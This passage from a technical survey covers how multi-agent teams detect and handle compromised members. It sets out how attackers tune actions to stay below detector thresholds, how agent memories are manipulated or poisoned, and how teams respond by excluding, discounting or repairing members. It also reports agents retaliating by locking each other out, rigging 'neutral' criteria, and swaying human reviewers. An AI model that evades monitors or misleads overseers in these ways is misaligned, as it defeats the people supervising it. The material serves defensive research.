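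The truces may also have been easier to reach because all three agents ran the same model and reasoned in similar ways. And a truce didn't necessarily give the users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their own orders. In one episode, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust.

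Conflicts like this are likely when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that an act can be loyal to one person and a failure for another. Agents can sometimes use their own situation to guess that another agent has such a conflict. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents represent employees who have private wishes about whom to work with. In 62 runs, an agent considered whether another was hiding a wish like its own employee's. One wondered, "Maybe Alice also doesn't want to work with Bob!"

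## Attackers who imitate normal behavior

Most of the attacks in the earlier tests were not designed to avoid detection. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and chooses its behavior to stay below the alarm threshold. It could make a compromised forager collect food normally most of the time and fail only where failure looks ordinary. Goal recognition has a similar weakness because an agent can plan a path that hides its destination.

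### The attacker's problem

Kazari and colleagues gave the attacker every advantage when they tested their 2023 detector. It knows what each observer predicts the compromised teammate will do, and the score at which each observer will raise a flag. It tries to make the team's reward as low as possible while keeping its expected normality score at or above every observer's threshold:

minimize E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(t) ] subject to E[ cᵢ(t) ] ≥ θᵢ for every observer i and every step t.

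Here R(t) is the team's reward at step t, cᵢ(t) is the normality score observer i has calculated by that step, and θᵢ is that observer's threshold. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less.

The problem is hard to solve directly because the normality score averages over past steps, so the price of an odd action depends on what the attacker did earlier. Kazari and colleagues therefore replace the limits at each step with a single limit on the discounted total of the single-step scores zᵢ(t):

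E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ zᵢ(t) ] ≥ θᵢ / (1 − γ).

The right-hand side is the total for an agent that scores exactly θᵢ at every step. Any attack that meets the original limits also meets this one. If the expected windowed average is never below θᵢ, neither is the expected average over the first T steps, because those steps divide into windows. The discounted total, multiplied by 1 − γ, is a weighted average of these running averages, so it is also at least θᵢ.

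The relaxed problem therefore allows every attack the original allows, and possibly others, so its most damaging attack is at least as bad as the original's. A defender who solved it exactly would know the most damage an attack could do while remaining undetectable on average.

An attack that is undetectable on average can still raise alarms in many individual episodes. Suppose the threshold is −1.5 and the attacker's expected score is −1.4 at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between episodes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the score at any given step will be below the threshold in about 31% of episodes. The observer will flag an even larger share, because it flags an episode if the score is too low at any step.

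#### The price of an odd action

The standard way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a price. The Lagrangian adds each observer's limit to the attacker's objective, multiplied by a weight λᵢ. For fixed weights, the attacker's problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward at each step:

−R(t) + Σᵢ λᵢ zᵢ(t).

The score is 0 for the action an observer considers most likely and negative for all others, so the attacker is penalized for every surprising action. In the earlier example of a forager next to food, stepping south scored −2.48. With one observer and a weight of 0.5, the attacker benefits from that step only if it does at least 1.24 points more harm than loading the food. A weight of 0 gives the undisguised hijacker from the earlier tests, and a very high weight gives an agent that nearly always does what its observers expect.

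The attacker can alternate between training a policy and adjusting the weights to find the right weights for given thresholds. It raises λᵢ if the scores are too low for observer i and lowers it if they are higher than necessary. This approaches the optimal attack if each round of training finds a good enough policy. In their experiments, Kazari and colleagues instead trained several attackers with different fixed weights. Better training might have found a more damaging attack, so their results don't give an upper bound on the damage.

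### What concealment costs the attacker

In both StarCraft II battles and in Tag, attackers that were harder to detect did less damage. To look normal, they had to act more like the honest teammate, which helped the team. In the larger battle, observers still caught an attacker with an average weight of 0.015 in fewer than ten steps, with almost no false positives. At a weight of 0.025, the attacker's score no longer dropped much when the attack began.

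The exception was the foraging game, where one attacker did as much damage as the undisguised hijacker but observers detected it in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the foragers' observations may have too little in common or that the task may require very precise coordination, which are the two limits on prediction described earlier.

The observers' views must have contained some useful information, because the detector had an AUC of 0.979 against the undisguised hijacker. That information may have been enough for the detector to recognize actions that foragers rarely take, but not enough to recognize common actions taken at the wrong moment, such as trying to load a heavy item after the partner has left.

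#### The 2025 results

The 2025 detector also flags scores that are too high, so Kazari and colleagues changed the attacker's reward to

−( R(t) + Σᵢ λᵢ |zᵢ(t) − m| ),

where m is the honest average. They trained two disguised attackers for each game, the second with a heavier weight on concealment. The table shows the team's average reward and the detector's AUC.

| Game | Reward, no attack | Reward, hijacked | Reward, light disguise | Reward, heavy disguise | AUC, light | AUC, heavy |
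|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 | −96.9 | −89.6 | 0.929 | 0.954 |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 | 65.1 | 69.2 | 0.988 | 0.968 |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 30.1 | 0.992 | 0.912 |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 | 95.5 | 139.3 | 0.907 | 0.876 |

The trade-off is clearest in Pistonball, where the heavily disguised attacker did almost 40% less damage than the hijacker and lowered the detector's AUC from 0.999 to 0.876. In most games, the detector caught disguised attacks about as quickly as undisguised ones, though this counts only the attacks it caught.

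The World Comm results again fit poorly with Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only low-impact attacks can partly escape detection. The heavily disguised attacker and the random attacker did almost the same damage, about two thirds of the hijacker's, but the detector's AUC was 0.912 against the disguised attacker and 0.677 against the random one. An attacker aiming for that much damage would have been harder to detect if it had acted at random than if it had used everything it knew about the detector.

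Kazari and colleagues explain this by the victim's normal behavior closely resembling such attacks. But if its honest actions were close to random, replacing them with random ones should do little harm. It seems more likely that they only look random to its teammates. The expected honest score of −4.5 implies that the victim's actions have nine dimensions, so it must have been the team's leader, the only member whose actions have that many. The leader can always see every agent, but agents in forests can be hidden from the other members, so its teammates would often have been unable to see what it was responding to.

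Relative to the damage they did, the disguised attackers were not the hardest to detect. In Multiwalker, doubling the weight on concealment made the attack less damaging and easier to detect. The concealment penalty may be part of the reason. An honest walking robot's score typically misses its average by about 1.1 at each step, so the penalty favors scores that are steadier than an honest robot's. It also discourages shifts in the average that are too small to exceed CUSUM's slack. A more carefully designed attacker might do more damage at the same risk of detection.

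### Statistical limits on stealth

Experiments like these show only what particular attackers achieved against particular detectors. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) proves limits that apply to every detector. In its setting, an attacker replaces the commands sent to a machine, and the machine's controller looks for signs of this in noisy measurements. The attacker knows the equations that govern the machine and the original commands but can't predict the noise.

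Let ε be the KL divergence per step between the attacked measurements and normal ones. If a detector must catch the attack with a fixed probability, its chance of a false alarm after k steps shrinks no faster than roughly e^(−εk). Making ε ten times smaller therefore makes detection take ten times as long, as in the delay formula for sequential alarms.

Closeness to normal also limits the damage, which Bai and colleagues measure as the extra squared error in the controller's predictions, relative to the normal variance of its residuals. With N measured quantities, the extra error is at most N(δ − 1), where δ is the solution, no smaller than 1, of

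δ = 1 + 2ε/N + log δ.

If ε is 0, then δ is 1 and the extra error is 0, so an attack that leaves the measurements statistically unchanged can't cause this kind of damage. The table shows the limits for one measured quantity. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Divergence per step (ε) | Steps for a 0.1% chance of false alarm | Maximum extra error per step | Total extra error by then |
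|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 0.77 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 691 | 0.21 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 6,908 | 0.065 | 450 |

A subtler attack does less harm at each step but can do more in total before anyone detects it. For small ε, the damage per step falls with the square root of ε, while the time to detection grows in proportion to 1/ε. This favors subtle attacks when damage accumulates over a long mission, as when a machine slowly wears out. In a 50-step game, a more obvious attack would do more harm because the game would end before the subtle attack's damage could add up.

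Bai and colleagues also describe an attack that reaches the limit in systems where commands can produce any desired pattern of measurements. It makes the controller's residuals slightly larger but avoids repetition in them, which would give a detector extra evidence. The attacker needs to know only the machine's equations and the original commands. Knowing the machine's exact state as well wouldn't let it do more damage.

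#### Where undetectable attacks can do serious damage

The theorem covers linear systems with Gaussian noise. It excludes systems with zero dynamics, which are hidden motions that let colluding nodes mislead a network without changing any residual. It also measures damage only by the effect on the controller's predictions. In a team whose members observe different things, an undetectable attack can still do severe damage.

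Suppose a light turns red or green at random, and a robot must press the matching button. Its teammates can see which button it presses but not the light. A compromised robot that always presses the wrong button still presses each one half the time, as an honest robot would. The team fails every time, but the divergence between the compromised robot's button presses and an honest robot's is zero, so no analysis of the presses could reveal the attack. The foraging and World Comm results may be milder cases of the same problem.

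*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) extends the trade-off to attacks on the actions of a reinforcement learning agent. Its method finds the least detectable attack that causes at least a chosen loss of reward. Engineers can then compare policies by how detectable sabotage would be under each. For example, they might accept a slightly less efficient foraging policy if it would be harder for a saboteur to imitate.

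An attacker can also alternate between honest and hostile behavior. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an attacker positioned between a learning agent and its environment. A slightly modified detector can still catch, with high probability, an attacker that keeps switching its attack on and off, as long as the attack is active for a nonzero share of the time in the long run. A single brief attack takes up a negligible share of a long mission, so such a guarantee offers little protection against it.

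### Evasion in language-model teams

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested teams of specialists that each hold part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist gives a coordinator a short written summary and a copy of its model's internal working memory. The memory carries more information than the summary, but neither people nor ordinary text filters can read it.

A simple statistical filter caught all 65 crude manipulations of this memory without rejecting any honest specialist, but it caught none of 65 attacks designed to stay within the normal range. Those attacks reduced correct answers from 21 to 5. A filter trained to recognize manipulated memories also failed to reject any of the 65 malicious specialists when their attack took the filter into account. The team then answered 6 questions correctly, compared with 7 when it discarded specialists at random.

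The successful attacks required full access to the coordinator's model. Manipulations without that access also evaded the simple filter but did much less damage, leaving at least 16 correct answers. The main tests used a small open-weight model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones, but the tests still show that a perfect result against crude attacks can be misleading.

### Defenses that are harder to evade

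One response is to train the detector against attackers that keep adapting to it. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) does this for organized manipulation of online discussion. After training several detectors, the researchers froze each one and trained new attackers to evade it. In the worst case, the new attackers evaded a conventionally trained detector 81% of the time and the best detector trained against adapting attackers 23% of the time. Each new attacker had only 100 rounds of training and might have evaded detection more often with more.

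Changing the detector unpredictably could also help. When Kazari and colleagues replaced CUSUM with a windowed average, the AUC against the heavily disguised attack in World Comm rose from 0.91 to 0.97. In Pistonball, it fell from 0.88 to 0.81, so neither rule is always better. An attacker unsure which rule it faces has to evade both, which should limit the harm it can do. But no choice of rule could expose the robot that presses the wrong button, because the data would be normal whichever rule was used.

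#### Random checks

A team can catch a saboteur that imitates normal behavior by checking some of its work. Suppose the team redoes a random 10% of each teammate's jobs, and redoing a job always reveals any sabotage. After 22 sabotaged jobs, the team has about a 90% chance of having caught at least one, however normal the teammate looks. The checks have to be unpredictable, or a saboteur will behave well whenever one is due. They are weak protection against a single large act of sabotage, which they would miss nine times out of ten.

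The team can reduce that risk by checking important jobs more often. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) treats a similar problem in computer security as a game. The defender can investigate only a few alerts in each period, the attacker can launch only a limited number of attacks, and each kind of attack causes a different loss if it goes undetected. If the defender always investigated the most serious alerts first, the attacker could learn to use only attacks that trigger minor ones. Also investigating some less serious alerts makes that strategy riskier for the attacker.

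#### Securing the channel

Cryptography can protect messages from tampering in transit. Brito and Baquero attach a code to each memory that depends on its contents, its sender and a secret key. If anyone without the key alters the memory after it is sent, the code no longer matches. In their tests, the check accepted all 774 unaltered memories and rejected all 295 altered ones. Unlike a statistical filter, the check doesn't depend on whether the altered memory looks normal.

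After a failed check, the coordinator can discard that specialist's memory and use the others. This restored correct answers to 22 of 65, about the same as with no attack. But a compromised specialist can attach a valid code to a false memory of its own. The check would accept it because the memory comes from that specialist and nobody has changed it since.

#### Verifying what happened

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studies an attack in which someone with permission to write to an agent's memory adds notes implying that a safety step has already taken place. The agent reads the notes as its own and skips the step. For example, it may add a medical record without validating the source.

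Their defense relies on a log rather than on how the notes look. The trusted software that carries out the agent's actions records every safety step it performs in this log, which is protected by a secret key. When the agent tries to skip a step, a program checks the log for a matching entry for the same subject and makes the agent perform the step if there is none. The table compares this defense with others for agents running GPT-4o, when the attacker has reworded its notes to avoid suspicious phrases.

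| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 99% | 67% |
| Anomaly detector | 85% | 100% |
| Signed notes | 99% | 100% |
| Always repeating the step | 0% | 0% |
| Log of completed steps | 0% | 100% |

The wording filter had stopped every attack that used the original notes. Signatures failed because the attacker controlled a component that was allowed to sign. The anomaly detector failed because some false notes looked more ordinary than real ones. The attack also worked better on GPT-4o than on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where it succeeded 44% of the time with no defense. Rahman and Kim attribute this to the stronger model's better understanding of what the reworded notes implied.

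A team could use the same kind of log to check a teammate's claim that it has tested a program. The log protects only the decisions someone has connected to it, and only while the key stays secret. An old entry can also mislead, because a source may have changed since it passed validation. And because an entry proves only that the tests ran, a compromised agent could still write a program that passes them but contains a flaw they don't cover.

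Checking results is harder when several agents produce them together. A saboteur that reaches the heavy food late makes no false claim that its partners could check against a log. They can verify that nobody collected the food, but this doesn't prove sabotage, because an honest forager could have been just as late if another agent was in its way.

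## Responding to a flagged teammate

A team usually has to respond to a flag before it knows whether the flag is correct. Excluding the teammate prevents further harm if it is malicious but loses a useful member if it is honest. Milder responses preserve more of an honest teammate's contribution but may leave a saboteur with some influence.

### When exclusion is worthwhile

Let p be the probability that the flagged teammate is malicious. Let V be the cost of excluding an honest teammate, and H the extra cost of keeping a malicious one instead of excluding it. Exclusion costs (1 − p)V on average, and keeping the teammate costs pH. The team should therefore exclude the teammate when

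p > V / (V + H).

If excluding a harmless teammate loses 2 units of value (V = 2) and keeping a malicious one does 18 units of harm (H = 18), exclusion is justified only when the teammate is more than 10% likely to be malicious. When attacks are rare, even a good detector's flags may be right only 9% of the time. At that probability, the expected loss is 1.82 from excluding the teammate and 1.62 from keeping it, so the flag doesn't justify exclusion, but it may justify a check. If a check always reveals the truth in time to prevent the harm, it is worth running as long as it uses no more than 1.62 units of value.

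| Situation | V | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teammate | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Nobody else can do its job | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| The harm is irreversible | 2 | 198 | 1% |

If nobody else can do the teammate's job, H may also be lower, because a compromised agent might still do part of it. If the harm is irreversible, as when an agent leaks private data, the 9% chance that the flagged teammate is malicious is more than enough to justify exclusion. The team would then exclude about ten honest members for every malicious one.

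Waiting for more evidence is often better than deciding immediately. Suppose the team watches the teammate for one more episode and excludes it only if it is flagged again. The detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest teammates, and its errors in the two episodes are independent. If a malicious teammate does 2 of its 18 points of harm while the team waits, the average loss falls from 1.62 to about 0.27. If it does all 18 points at once, the average loss with waiting is 1.64, slightly more than if the team never acted. The second flag is also much weaker evidence if a harmless habit caused the first, because the same habit will probably cause another.

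Suspending the teammate during the wait prevents the harm, and the team loses only a little work. But a suspended teammate produces no new behavior to judge, so the evidence has to be gathered another way, such as by redoing its last job.

A broken teammate can do as much harm as a hostile one, so for this decision p should cover every cause that would make the harm continue.

### Exclusion

G-Safeguard, the graph-based detector for language-model teams, cuts a flagged agent's outgoing links, so the agent still receives messages but its teammates no longer receive its replies. If the flag is wrong, the team loses whatever only that agent knew. If the agents are connected in a chain, the team also loses everything the agent would have passed on from others. Wang and colleagues mention filtering the agent's messages or alerting the user as alternatives. They also acknowledge that an attacker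 has already misled some other agents by the time G-Safeguard identifies it.

Excluding a teammate can harm the team even when the flag is right. *When Agents Go Rogue* compares exclusion with repair, using AcMAS, in teams under attack. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. HotPotQA questions require facts from several documents, and the team that answers them has five specialists, including one that retrieves documents and one that writes the final answer.

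| | CSQA | GSM8K | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.1 |
| Attack, no defense | 16.1 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Attack, exclusion by G-Safeguard | 78.9 | 63.9 | 35.5 |
| Attack, repair by AcMAS | 98.6 | 81.3 | 61.9 |

These results give a rough estimate of the exclusion threshold. On HotPotQA, exclusion left the team 26.6 points below its normal level but 31.1 points above its level with no defense. If wrongly excluding an honest specialist would also lower performance by 26.6 points, the threshold is 26.6/(26.6 + 31.1), or 46%. The same calculation for CSQA gives 24%. Both estimates are probably too high, because some of the loss under G-Safeguard comes from attackers it missed.

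### Discounting

A team that combines its members' answers can keep a suspect but reduce its influence. Suppose five agents vote on a question, and the team weights each vote by the voter's trust score. Agents A, B, C and D have weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. E had a weight of 0.9 until a detector flagged it. In the first case below, A and B vote for the right answer and C and D for the wrong one. In the second, A and D are right and B and C are wrong.

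| | Right answer, without E | Wrong answer, without E | E keeps 0.9 | E gets 0.2 | E excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E is hostile and votes wrong | 1.6 | 1.3 | Wrong wins | Right wins | Right wins |
| E is honest and votes right | 1.4 | 1.5 | Right wins | Right wins | Wrong wins |

With a weight of 0.2, E can change the result only when the others are almost tied. This limits the damage a hostile E can do, but it also means an honest E can't correct the result when the others favor the wrong answer by more than 0.2.

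Free text is harder to weight than votes. Ebrahimi and colleagues convert each answer into an embedding, average the embeddings using the agents' credibility scores as weights, and return the answer whose embedding is closest to the average. Some contributions, such as deleting a file, can't be weighted at all because they can't take partial effect.

Discounting a suspect's vote also comes too late if it has already persuaded the other voters. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists use to describe how people's opinions change in a group. They found that it closely matched discussions among language models. In a simplified version, an agent's next belief is

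b(t+1) = γs + (1 − γ) × (trust-weighted average of the other agents' beliefs),

where s is its initial belief and γ is its stubbornness, from 0 to 1. Suppose the honest agents all start out certain of the right answer, while one attacker insists on a wrong one. If each honest agent gives the attacker a share w of its trust, its belief in the wrong answer eventually settles at

(1 − γ)w / (γ + (1 − γ)w).

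When the honest agents' attachment to their original view (γ) is 0.1 and the attacker's share of trust (w) is 0.25, the attacker's influence on their final view is 69%. Reducing w to 0.05 lowers this to 31%. But if γ is 0, the attacker's influence reaches 100% for any w above 0, so discounting the attacker only delays its success. To prevent this, the honest agents have to keep some attachment to their original view, or the team has to stop the discussion early.

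Abedini and colleagues point out that very stubborn agents have trouble reaching agreement and that adding honest agents takes a lot of resources. Their defense instead adjusts how much the agents trust one another during the discussion. They report that it also works against attackers that adapt to it.

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes a system that discounts individual messages as well as agents, filtering out messages that fail a check and recording each agent's violations. One wrongly rejected message does little harm to an honest agent, though repeated wrongful rejections would still damage its record.

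### Repair

Repairing a teammate keeps its skills on the team. Recalibrating a camera may be enough to fix a robot's localization error. Bossens and colleagues describe a method that compares a robot's symptoms with a database of known faults and their solutions. If it finds no match, a human operator has to supply the solution.

In language-model teams, the right response to a flagged agent depends on whether it is an attacker or an honest agent that believed one. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call an honest agent infected if it first gave the right answer and later switched to the attacker's. Infected agents keep spreading the false claim after the attacker is gone. In one experiment, attack success was 30 percentage points higher in tool attacks and 11 points higher in memory attacks when the defense dealt only with attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents.

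INFA-GUARD estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. An infected agent must have received the false claim from another agent, so if an agent looks infected but none of its neighbors looks suspicious, the system either clears the agent or reconsiders its neighbors.

It then replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker. Infected agents stay on the team, and a language model removes harmful content from their replies. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, after three rounds for randomly linked teams of GPT-4o-mini agents.

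| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, CSQA | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| False answers, MMLU | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| False answers, GSM8K | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Tool instructions, InjecAgent | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

Zhou and colleagues state that INFA-GUARD had the lowest attack success in every scenario, but tool attacks on teams running Qwen3-235B were the one exception. These attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against a rival defense, AgentSafe, compared with 3.7% against INFA-GUARD.

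The replacement copies the "safest" agent's role, memory and tools as well as its model. This does little harm when every member answers the same question. In the HotPotQA team, however, replacing the document retriever with a copy of the final writer would leave two writers and no retriever. And if the "safest" agent were an attacker that the detector had missed, the team would gain a second attacker.

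AcMAS leaves the agent in its role and changes its activations while it writes a new response:

h_new = h + λ(μ − h),

where h is the agent's activations, μ is the average from clean runs, and λ is the strength of the correction. The strength rises from 0 at the detection threshold to 1 for agents that are very far from normal. Each correction adds about 12% to the time the model takes to respond.

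The clearest evidence for repairing a flagged teammate rather than excluding it comes from a HotPotQA test that used the same detector with both responses. With repair, the team produced a final answer 98% of the time and 5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 68% and 15% with exclusion.

It isn't obvious why the repair works so well. At full strength, the formula replaces the agent's activations with an average over past tasks, which contains nothing specific to the current question. In one example, an agent's memory contains a false note that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England, and after the repair the team correctly answers South Africa. The repair doesn't delete the note, so the answer presumably came from the model's training. For a fact that appears only in the team's own documents, the team would probably have to clean the memory too.

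### Giving the job to someone else

Teams can also reassign a failing member's job without determining why that member failed. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes STEAM, a set of rules for teams such as simulated helicopter companies. Engineers specify how the team's task depends on its members' roles, such as whether it needs all of several roles or just one, or whether one role depends on another. When a role fails, the agents use these relationships to work out whether the whole task has failed. For example, a group of helicopters flying in formation behind a leader can tolerate the loss of a follower but not of the leader.

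If a critical role has failed, the team looks for a substitute in four steps:

1. The members work out who has the necessary abilities. Whoever caused the failure isn't eligible.
2. They rule out anyone whose current role is also critical.
3. A remaining candidate takes the role and announces this to the team.
4. The substitute drops any old commitments that conflict with the new role.

If nobody can take over, the team abandons the task together, and no member may abandon it without telling the others. In the helicopter simulation, the team abandons the task by returning to base.

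*ALLIANCE*, Lynne Parker's 1990s design for teams of mobile robots, has no leader and relies on two simulated motivations. Impatience makes a robot increasingly inclined to take over a task that another robot isn't completing. Acquiescence makes a robot give up a task when its own efforts aren't working. Parker demonstrated it on robots doing a laboratory version of hazardous waste cleanup.

A takeover of this kind does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, because the original robot is free to do something else. Both designs were meant to handle faults, though, and a saboteur could volunteer for a critical role in STEAM or keep a task in ALLIANCE by appearing to make progress. A team that expects attacks would have to stop suspects from taking over other jobs, as well as from returning to those they have already failed.

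### Planning around an unidentified saboteur

All these responses require the team to suspect a particular member. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (August 2026) presents a method that learns plans that work reasonably well whatever the compromised members do, without ever identifying them. In the foraging game, such a plan might send three strong foragers to food that needs only two.

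A central learner assigns an action to every agent at each step. A fixed group of agents, unknown to the learner, sees all the assignments and can replace its own actions before the team acts. The learner sees the reward and the resulting state, but not what the agents did.

The aim is a high security value, which is the total reward a policy guarantees against the worst the group could do. For each planned action, the group's possible replacements produce a range of outcomes. The learner never has to know which agent caused an outcome, only how bad the outcomes of a plan can get. Each episode has four stages:

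1. The learner predicts the rewards and states that would follow from each policy.
2. It keeps the hypotheses about worst-case outcomes that still fit the earlier episodes.
3. It chooses a random mix of policies. The mix should do nearly as well as any remaining hypothesis says is possible, unless running it would reveal that the hypothesis is wrong.
4. It runs one policy from the mix and uses the results to improve its predictions.

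Security regret measures how far the policies' security values fall short of the best possible one, added up over all episodes. With S states, A joint actions and H steps per episode, the paper proves that after K episodes the expected regret is at most on the order of

H²S√(AK) + D,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term grows more slowly than K, so its contribution per episode shrinks toward zero. D is the expected response gap, which measures how much worse the attackers could have made the team's results than they did.

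No algorithm can avoid the response gap in general. Suppose a team can use either of two routes, and a compromised robot is able to block one of them but never does. Both routes work every time, so the team can't learn which is safe. For any algorithm the team uses, at least one choice of vulnerable route leads the team to take that route at least half the time in expectation. An attacker that holds back can therefore keep the team unprepared for a later attack.

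The guarantee also requires a huge number of episodes. With ten steps per episode, 100 states and 25 joint actions, the paper's full formula gives a bound better than the trivial limit only after about 66 trillion episodes. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, so the method may learn much faster in practice. But stage 3 relies on a subroutine that finds a nearly optimal mix of policies, and the paper doesn't show that this subroutine can run in a reasonable time.

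Learning without identifying the saboteur avoids false accusations, but the saboteur stays on the team, and sending a third forager to every heavy item takes time that could be spent collecting other food. Hiding the plan may reduce this loss of time. If compromised agents must choose their actions before they see the current plan, the team can sometimes guarantee a better result by picking its plans at random.

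### Letting a teammate return

A team should reinstate an excluded member once the probability that it would do harm falls far enough below the exclusion threshold. An excluded member can't earn back trust through ordinary work, so the team might give it trial jobs whose results nobody relies on. Enough of these jobs will probably reveal a fault, but a saboteur can behave well until the trial ends. Restoring the agent from a clean copy and clearing its memory is better evidence of safety, because it removes many possible causes of harm.

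When a team uses discounting, the formula for trust determines how fast a member regains it. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the beta reputation formula brings an agent with a long record of only failures above 0.5 after seven successes. Recovery is much slower under the credibility formula used by Ebrahimi and colleagues. At a learning rate of 0.2, an agent that contributes a fifth of each perfect answer raises its score by 4% of its current value each time, and needs 59 answers to climb from 0.05 to 0.5. If its low score reduces its contribution to a twentieth, it needs 232. Under this formula, an agent whose score reaches 0 can never recover. Slow recovery hinders saboteurs that alternate between good and bad conduct, but it also prolongs the harm of a false accusation.

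#### Appeals to a human

A human reviewer can investigate causes the detector has no information about, such as a recent change in the agent's instructions. But an agent can also talk a reviewer into the wrong decision. OWASP (2025), which publishes guidance on software security, lists this among the ten main risks of AI agents and reports that agents' confident, polished explanations have led operators to approve harmful actions. Reviewers should therefore check the original logs as well as the explanations from the accused agent and its accusers. The team also has to limit how many cases it sends, because a reviewer may start dismissing flags without looking if more than 90% of them are false.

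#### Attackers who get honest members excluded

An attacker may be able to turn a team's defenses against its honest members. It can accuse them falsely, or disrupt their work until they behave in ways that are new to the detector. It can also persuade an honest agent to repeat a false claim, so that a detector that doesn't distinguish infected agents from attackers flags both. Or it can provoke an honest agent into retaliating. In Anthropic's experiment, agents with conflicting orders retaliated by locking one another out. Researchers have studied false accusations and infected agents, but there seems to be little direct evidence on how often an attacker could get honest members excluded by provoking them.

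Each wrongful exclusion makes the next one more damaging. Suppose a team of nine has two compromised members. If those two get five honest members excluded, the two honest members left are no longer a majority. Limiting exclusions would help. If the team is confident that at most two members are compromised, a third exclusion would mean that at least one of the three was a mistake, so the team should review the earlier cases before removing anyone else. Discounting and repair also reduce what attackers gain from provocation, because an honest member they discredit can still contribute.
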